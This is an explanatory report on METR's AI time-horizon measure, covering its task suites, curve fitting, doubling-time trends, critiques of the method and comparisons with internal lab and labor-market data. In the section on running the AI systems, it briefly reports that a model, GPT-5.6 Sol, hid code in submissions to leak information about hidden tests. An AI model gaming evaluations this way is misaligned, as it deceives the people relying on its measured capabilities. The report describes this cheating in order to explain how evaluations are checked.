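| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data files to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

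A computer scores every task automatically, so METR doesn't need judges.

METR timed the tasks by collecting more than 800 attempts by skilled people, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3. The geometric mean suits a method that counts in doublings because a person who takes three times as long as usual cancels out one who takes a third as long.

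Unsuccessful attempts don't count toward a task's length. This is a weakness, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task can take longer than six hours, but the average doesn't reflect this. For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates instead.

### Running the AI systems

METR connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before running the model on the main suite. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. METR now runs each model six times per task, or roughly 1,000 runs in all, and usually needs at least one or two weeks to complete the runs and check the results.

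METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, it sets a pass mark based on what people achieved. On RE-Bench, for instance, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Reviewers also look for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test. METR's (2026) summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describes a model that hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The measured horizon can depend heavily on how reviewers count such runs.

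Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### From success rates to a horizon

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. The curve uses log-odds, also called the logit: the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The log-odds are 0 when success and failure are equally likely, about 1.39 when the success rate is 80%, and negative when failure is more likely. For a task that takes a person time t, METR's model is:

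logit p(t) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate, a is the log-odds of success on a task that takes one unit of time, such as one minute, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, except that METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take as a task's difficulty instead of inferring the difficulty from the results.

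At the 50% horizon the log-odds are 0, so a = b·log₂(t), which gives:

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

At 80% the odds are four to one, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t again gives:

80% time horizon = 2^((a − 1.39)/b)

Suppose an AI system succeeds in 77% of its runs on 32-minute tasks and 23% of its runs on 512-minute tasks. The log-odds of success are about 1.2 and −1.2. They fall by 2.4 over four doublings of task length, so b, the drop per doubling, is 0.6. Since 32 minutes is five doublings of one minute, a, the log-odds at one minute, is 1.2 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.2. The 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. A real fit uses every task in the suite but works the same way.

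| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 8% |

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for this system. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

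The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.39/b), which depends only on how steeply success falls with length. In the example the ratio is about 5, typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. Older models had about the same 80% horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5 was mainly better at the longer tasks. A user who needs reliable results would have noticed much less progress than the 50% horizon suggests.

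### Common misreadings

People often misinterpreted the original plot, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. METR addresses many of the misunderstandings in an FAQ.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an AI system can work. The hours measure how hard the task is. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. If an agent took a week to produce something a person could make in an hour, it would have completed a one-hour task.

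A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest. This pattern limits the benefit of running the model several times and keeping the best answer. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, no number of attempts would solve more than about two-thirds of the tasks.

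The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an experienced employee. Ngo's definition of t-AGI left open whether the expert already knows the project, which greatly affects how long a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents performed as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

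An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job for a day. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and results that can be checked, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no computer can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

METR has limited staff and skips some releases, so its list of published horizons isn't a complete ranking of AI systems either. In May 2026, for example, it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

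### The trend from 2019 to 2025

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points fall on a straight line, and its slope is the number of doublings per year.

Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025 and later added OpenAI's o3, released that April. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 3,300-fold in 74 months, or 11.7 doublings at an average of 6.3 months each. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, partly because o3 was above the trend. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

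Kwa and colleagues also compared samples of failed runs from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32, while failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples aren't strictly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more of the easy tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. Still, they suggest that part of the growth in task length came from agents learning to recover from mistakes.

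The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on randomly resampled data. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew a random set of task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and recalculated the trend. Resampling whole families accounts for the fact that a model that can do one task in a family can probably do the others.

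The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long. But if all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, each point on the plot moves up by one doubling and the slope of the line doesn't change.

Several other checks supported the seven-month figure. Changing how the analysis weighted the tasks or fitted the curves made little difference. Leaving out the 66 very short tasks and using only models from 2023 to 2025 produced a trend that agreed with the one since 2019. METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, but both fitted the data much worse than steady doubling.

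But there were already signs that progress had sped up. The trend among 2024 models alone had a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster rate because only seven leading models had come out in 2024 and early 2025.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method with 228 tasks. It added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less, which was no longer enough to measure the newest models.

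When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a suite, its 50% horizon is longer than any task tested, so the estimate depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds at 77% of them, which is log-odds of 1.2. If b, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, is 0.6, the log-odds reach zero after two doublings, at 32 hours, but if b is 0.4, they reach zero after three, at 64 hours. A difference in slope that is hard to detect in the data can therefore double the estimated horizon.

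Even the larger suite was nearly saturated within weeks, as the best models could do most of its hardest tasks. According to Cotra, this made the confidence intervals much wider. Claude Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings, or over a year of progress even at one doubling every four months. She adds that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long ones were more often guesses. METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

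The trend since 2023 was faster than the one since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, which fits the period since 2023, while the seven-month figure covers 2019 to early 2025. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

METR assumed that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, used a flexible curve instead, and the resulting horizons predicted held-out results better. The choice of curve therefore affects the estimates, even when the runs are the same.

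### The November 2026 update

METR's latest suite, TH2, is meant to measure models that are too capable for the earlier suites to measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these.

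Leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of those tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are from The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A work week presumably means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. At this doubling rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

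| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | TH2 |

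A rough calculation from the table supports the faster pace. The horizon grew from o3's 110 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in 17 months, which is about 4.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. The comparison is loose because the two horizons come from different suites and the 40-hour figure is a round number.

The new figures have a different weakness from the old ones. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most of the original tasks. Estimating is understandable, since timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks would be slow and expensive, and many of the experts would fail. But estimated times can distort a trend, and this may have happened in an earlier check by Kwa and colleagues.

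Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. Its human times were estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. On these tasks the horizon doubled about every 70 days, about half the 143 days measured on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest tasks were shorter than the times METR's contractors took. Weak models can do only easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short, which made the later improvement look faster than it was.

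The lengths of the longest tasks in TH2 are probably the hardest to estimate, and errors in those estimates would affect the strongest models most. If the estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 20 hours, and the doubling time since o3 would be 4.9 months instead of 3.8. Estimates that were too short would have the opposite effect. Even a doubling time of 4.9 months is faster than the seven-month trend, so an error of this size would not eliminate the acceleration.

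### How much the human times matter

METR treats the time humans take on each task as an exact number, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis and accounted for the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

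The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as one would expect if METR's method makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because its contractors lack the background that professionals have in their daily work. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel.

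ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. It changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the latest rate. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be 17 or 92 hours for a different but equally reasonable group of people, with almost no effect on the doubling time.

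An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average expert would need. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

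## Whether task length measures general capability

METR's time horizons measure performance on one collection of mostly technical tasks, but many people treat them as a measure of general AI capability. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, METR's plot helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. That reading is sound only if longer tasks are harder for AI, both in software and in other fields, and if success on test tasks carries over to real work.

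### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

Task length does measure general capability on METR's own tasks, at least roughly. In the first suite, the logarithm of the time humans take explains 83% of the variation in models' average success. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 suspected that the very short tasks explained the good fit. A commenter who removed them found that success fell with length at almost the same rate, but that length now explained only 51% of the variation. One of the people who built the short tasks replied that a narrower range of lengths lowers this figure, which is true, but about half of the variation among the longer tasks still comes from something other than length.

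METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, f, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls:

logit p(t) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α reflects an AI's ability, and all 26 AIs share the slope β and the curve f. In a second model, f gives only the expected difficulty of a task of a given length. Each task, and each family of similar tasks, can be harder or easier than expected, and the model estimates these differences from the AIs' results. It also allows for an AI's repeated runs on a task tending to end the same way. If runs were independent, an AI's runs on a task should have all succeeded or all failed about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time.

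Both models predicted results on held-out task families better than a version of METR's formula did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, all three methods give nearly the same curve, so the new models change the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

The fitted curve of difficulty against human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To illustrate with invented slopes, suppose difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of human time above 30 minutes, but by only a tenth of a unit per doubling below that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one would then take a third of a unit of ability, and going from 30 minutes to five hours would take ten times as much. METR's plot shows both jumps as the same vertical distance because each is 3.3 doublings. Nguyen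 and Fithian conclude that the first jump is much easier. They also see no reason why tasks longer than the present ones should follow a straight line, so a trend extended to month-long tasks could run into another flat stretch or a steep one.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the second model's own horizons did. METR's numbers therefore seem to measure ability on this suite well, even where the conversion into minutes and hours is doubtful.

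### A checklist for validity

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging any measure of this kind. Applied to time horizons, they are roughly these:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that one wants to know about?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability explain the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and did the testers measure it accurately?
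4. Does human time predict which tasks AI will fail?
5. Does the same increase in the horizon mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale?

Their analysis assumes the answer to the first three questions is yes and tests only the last two. They list Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026) and shash42's post among the critiques of METR's work, and note that many critiques concern the first three.

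In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Lewis argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, and that nobody can say whether AI is speeding up without knowing that. A commenter on shash42's post gave an example. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, and METR put their horizons at 137 and 289 minutes. The horizon more than doubled with a gain of about five percentage points, which would look modest on a plot of plain scores.

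A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to shash42 that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve. The employee said it arises because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. This is a good defense of the trend as a description of the tasks AI can do, but it doesn't imply that Claude Opus 4.5 is twice as capable as GPT-5 in any wider sense.

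### How much the analysis matters

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much reasonable changes to the method would change the results. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was near the limit of what the suite could measure.

When Barry counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. A few such failures make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry's change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Other plausible curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

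Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many whose times are too long by chance, which inflates the best models' horizons. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises the horizons.

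Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. METR had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. This matters less for the trend than for comparing a time horizon with the length of tasks in a real job, because that comparison requires the horizon's actual value to be right.

### Tasks that developers also train for

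In 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and shash42 counted only 14 tasks of that length in METR's data. Most concerned cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and their topics were public. A developer could buy or generate training material on those topics, and if its model then solved one or two more tasks, the model's horizon would rise considerably. shash42 didn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but worried that developers train for these skills anyway, so the horizon measures what they concentrate on and is unlikely to generalize.

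Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a few tasks can affect a measured horizon. Its horizon was 59 minutes, although it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, but there were apparently only six of these, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse, which would mean that a safety policy shortened the model's measured horizon.

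One of the original paper's authors called the limited number and distribution of tasks one of the main reasons people overrate time horizons. METR has since added longer tasks, and Barry checked whether models do better on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models, leaving those tasks out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from machine-learning research tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had never solved and Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time.

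Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the high scores were probably legitimate, since the model is unusually good at optimization problems in general, and took the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect a result. That is reasonable evidence against memorized answers, but it doesn't address shash42's main worry, because a developer can train on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems without seeing METR's versions of them.

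### Tasks outside software

METR's July 2025 comparison across domains found a 40- to 100-fold gap between time horizons for software and for using a computer by sight. That is between five and seven doublings, or roughly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecaster could shift the software trend by two years if horizons in every domain grew at the same rate, but the comparison also found a domain in which the horizon hardly made sense.

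That domain was understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation there between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and questioned whether the metric was sound for such tasks. This could happen because a person may need two hours to answer a question about a two-hour film, even if the answer is visible in one frame.

A weak correlation between task length and success makes the horizon unstable. Suppose a small improvement raises an AI's success rate on tasks of some length from 50% to 55%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in a typical software result, the horizon grows by about a quarter. If they fall by only 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon four times as long, so a few lucky runs could look like a major advance.

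Mertens and colleagues (2026) later found a similarly weak link on a broad range of labor-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty may still work in such cases, provided it isn't tied to time. For robots in particular, they think the best measure of a task may be something other than time. The few seconds a person needs to tie a shoelace are a poor guide to how hard the task is for a machine.

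### Work that needs judgment

The open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in the November 2026 update are relevant to automating AI research. They included designing AI evaluations, at which the models had failed to satisfy METR's staff, and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

GPT-6 Astra can do about half of the software tasks that take a person a work week. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less time, so something other than length must make it hard for AI. The most likely reason is that nobody can quickly check the results, which hampers training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures at around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but notes that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have seen the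 same acceleration.

Results from other fields are more mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention others' analyses claiming that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Judgment is therefore probably not a single ability that AI lacks. A model can learn the established standards for designing a study, but the value of a question may become clear only years later.

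### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026), from September, described the company's system as a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 46% figure, because the intern works under human direction and the figure counts only unaided successes.

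The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models, a gap of about 2.4 in log-odds. If log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, switching from monitoring to writing this code lowers success as much as making a task 16 times longer. Part of the gap may be due to length, if the coding tasks were longer on average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, a cost that a time horizon doesn't reflect.

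In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such internal results with METR's trend. Naam calculated that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in the ratio from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements. This assumes that index scores and horizons are related in newer models as they were in older ones. A second comparison uses the best AI available on September 1, with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Given the 12-minute figure, the 33-fold ratio, which matches each company's model with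 its own index score, implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model.

| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon implied by Naam's ratios | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark horizon for the same model | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |

Both benchmark figures are well beyond METR's results for older models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The 80% horizon also changes most with the choice of curve. The exact ratio of 33 therefore deserves little confidence.

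A rough check without the Epoch index also shows a large gap. A curve that passes through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours reaches 50% at a little over two hours. METR's latest 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, nearly 20 times as long. OpenAI's agents may not all have used that model, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Differences in who the AI is compared with might explain much of Naam's 33-fold gap. METR times people who are new to each project, and on METR's own software these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's figures refer to tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If that person is an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code, the same tasks might take a METR contractor days. Correcting for this would reduce the gap to between twofold and sevenfold. METR and OpenAI may disagree less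 about what AI can do than about whose time to count, which is the third question on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist.

Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, and they could account for some of the rest. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, while people have completed most of METR's tasks. If one internal task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it can't exceed 80% however capable it is, and its 80% horizon can be close to zero.

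Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. But the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, about 1.05 in log-odds, suggests otherwise. At a slope of 0.4 to 0.6 per doubling, it means the horizon doubled every three to four months, close to METR's 3.6. Agents may have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

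Neither company's data cover Anthropic, whose models might do better on real work. METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

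## Curves of automation task by task

A forecaster who doubts that task length is a useful measure outside software can instead count the tasks AI completes. An automation curve plots the share of a defined set of tasks that AI completes to a stated standard, either against the date or against how long the tasks take people. Surveys of experts on when AI will manage each task on a list also produce such a curve, but it is based on opinion. The best recent evidence comes from tests in which people judge AI's work.

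### What a percentage of tasks depends on

"AI can do 60% of the work" means little until someone specifies which tasks are included, how good the results must be, who judges them and how much each task counts. The weighting is the easiest to overlook. For example, a hypothetical office manager has five tasks and a 40-hour week. Each task's hourly rate is what an employer would pay someone who did only that task.

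| Task | Hours a week | Hourly rate | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 6 | $20 | Yes |
| Entering invoices | 4 | $20 | Yes |
| Writing the weekly report | 2 | $40 | Yes |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 18 | $50 | No |
| Planning the budget | 10 | $60 | No |

AI can do three of the five tasks, or 60% by number. But those three take only 12 of the 40 hours (30%) and account for $280 of the $1,780 in wages (16%). If AI then learns to plan budgets, its share rises to 80% of tasks, 55% of hours and 49% of wages, so the same advance raises the wage curve more than the task curve.

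A count of tasks, like an equally weighted average, changes when one task is split into two. If "entering invoices" were two tasks, the first figure would be 67% instead of 60%. Weighting by hours or wages avoids this, but those weights change as people hand work over to AI. Once the manager spends the whole week on suppliers and budgets, a new survey of the job would find that AI can do none of it. To keep the curve from falling for this reason, a forecaster has to fix the weights in a base year.

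### Workers' grades for thousands of tasks

The broadest test so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to screen all 18,786 tasks and kept the 63% on which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task, with all the necessary information. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

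Five language models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and graded the five answers from 1 to 9. Nobody told the graders that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 to 3 means that most or all of the work needs redoing, 4 to 6 means that the answer is useful after editing, and 7 to 9 means that a manager could use it as it is.

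| Score | Meaning | Answers with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Every graded answer counts equally, so these shares are not weighted by hours or wages. The sample has 3,750 grades for work in the life, physical and social sciences and only 1,275 for food preparation and serving, which employs far more Americans.

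With 7 as the pass mark, the fitted curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(T)

Here T is the time a person needs for the task, apparently in minutes, since using hours would give a success rate of 71% instead of about 60% at the median length of 2.75 hours. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, or only 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate.

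Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve for each of 22 job families. These are five of them:

| Job family | Success rate | Average human time | Change in log-odds when time grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
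| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | +0.06 (not significant) |

In half of the families, task length had no statistically significant effect. Legal work had the lowest success rate even though its tasks were much shorter on average than those in computing. The 69% for installation and repair covers only tasks that a model could answer in text, not physical work such as fixing a boiler.

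### Crashing waves and rising tides

The paper's title refers to two possible patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then moves on to slightly longer ones. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at short and long tasks together. The slope of the curve determines which pattern occurs.

Suppose two AI systems each succeed at half of all tasks that take a human four hours. The first system's log-odds of success fall by 2 when the time a task takes a human grows tenfold, a steep slope typical of METR's software tests. The second system has the slope that Mertens and colleagues found. Both systems then improve by one unit of log-odds.

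| Human time | Steep curve, before and after | Flat curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 88% → 95% | 57% → 78% |
| 4 hours | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% |
| 40 hours | 12% → 27% | 43% → 67% |
| 400 hours | 2% → 5% | 37% → 61% |

With the flat curve, everyone notices the improvement at about the same time, but with the steep curve, someone whose work consists of 400-hour projects would hardly notice it and might be surprised by a later one.

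The grades fit the second pattern. Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments have several years to prepare, but workers can't protect themselves just by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently finds harder.

### A horizon of 100 hours, or a fifth of a second

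The 50% time horizon is unstable here for the same reason as in video understanding: length barely predicts success. The log-odds are zero where log₁₀(T) = 1.02/0.27 = 3.78, which is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. That is more than twice the work week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra, although the 41 models include small ones from 2023. Fitting the curve to stricter pass marks gives very different horizons:

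| Standard | Average success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27.0% | 0.2 seconds |

Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the average success rate by about ten percentage points but shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 40. The horizon is also sensitive to the statistical model. When Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation, the slope flattened from −0.27 to −0.17. If success at the median task length stays the same, that change alone lengthens the horizon from 100 hours to about 800.

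Doubling times have the same problem. Among the leading models, each year of progress added about 0.41 to the log-odds of success. That raised success rates by 8 to 10 percentage points but multiplied the horizon by about 22, which is one doubling every 2.7 months. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, the same gain would have multiplied the horizon by only 2.4. So although 2.7 months is shorter than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months for software, it is not evidence that AI is improving faster at office work. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

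### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The gap is probably larger for individual models, whose curves on METR's tasks typically have slopes nearer −2.

METR's shortest tasks don't explain it, because leaving them out changed the slope only to −0.99. Errors in the estimated times don't explain it either. They would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5. If METR's researchers estimate times as accurately as Barry thought, their typical error is about a factor of two. Workers recruited online may do worse, but they are unlikely to be off by a factor of 5.5.

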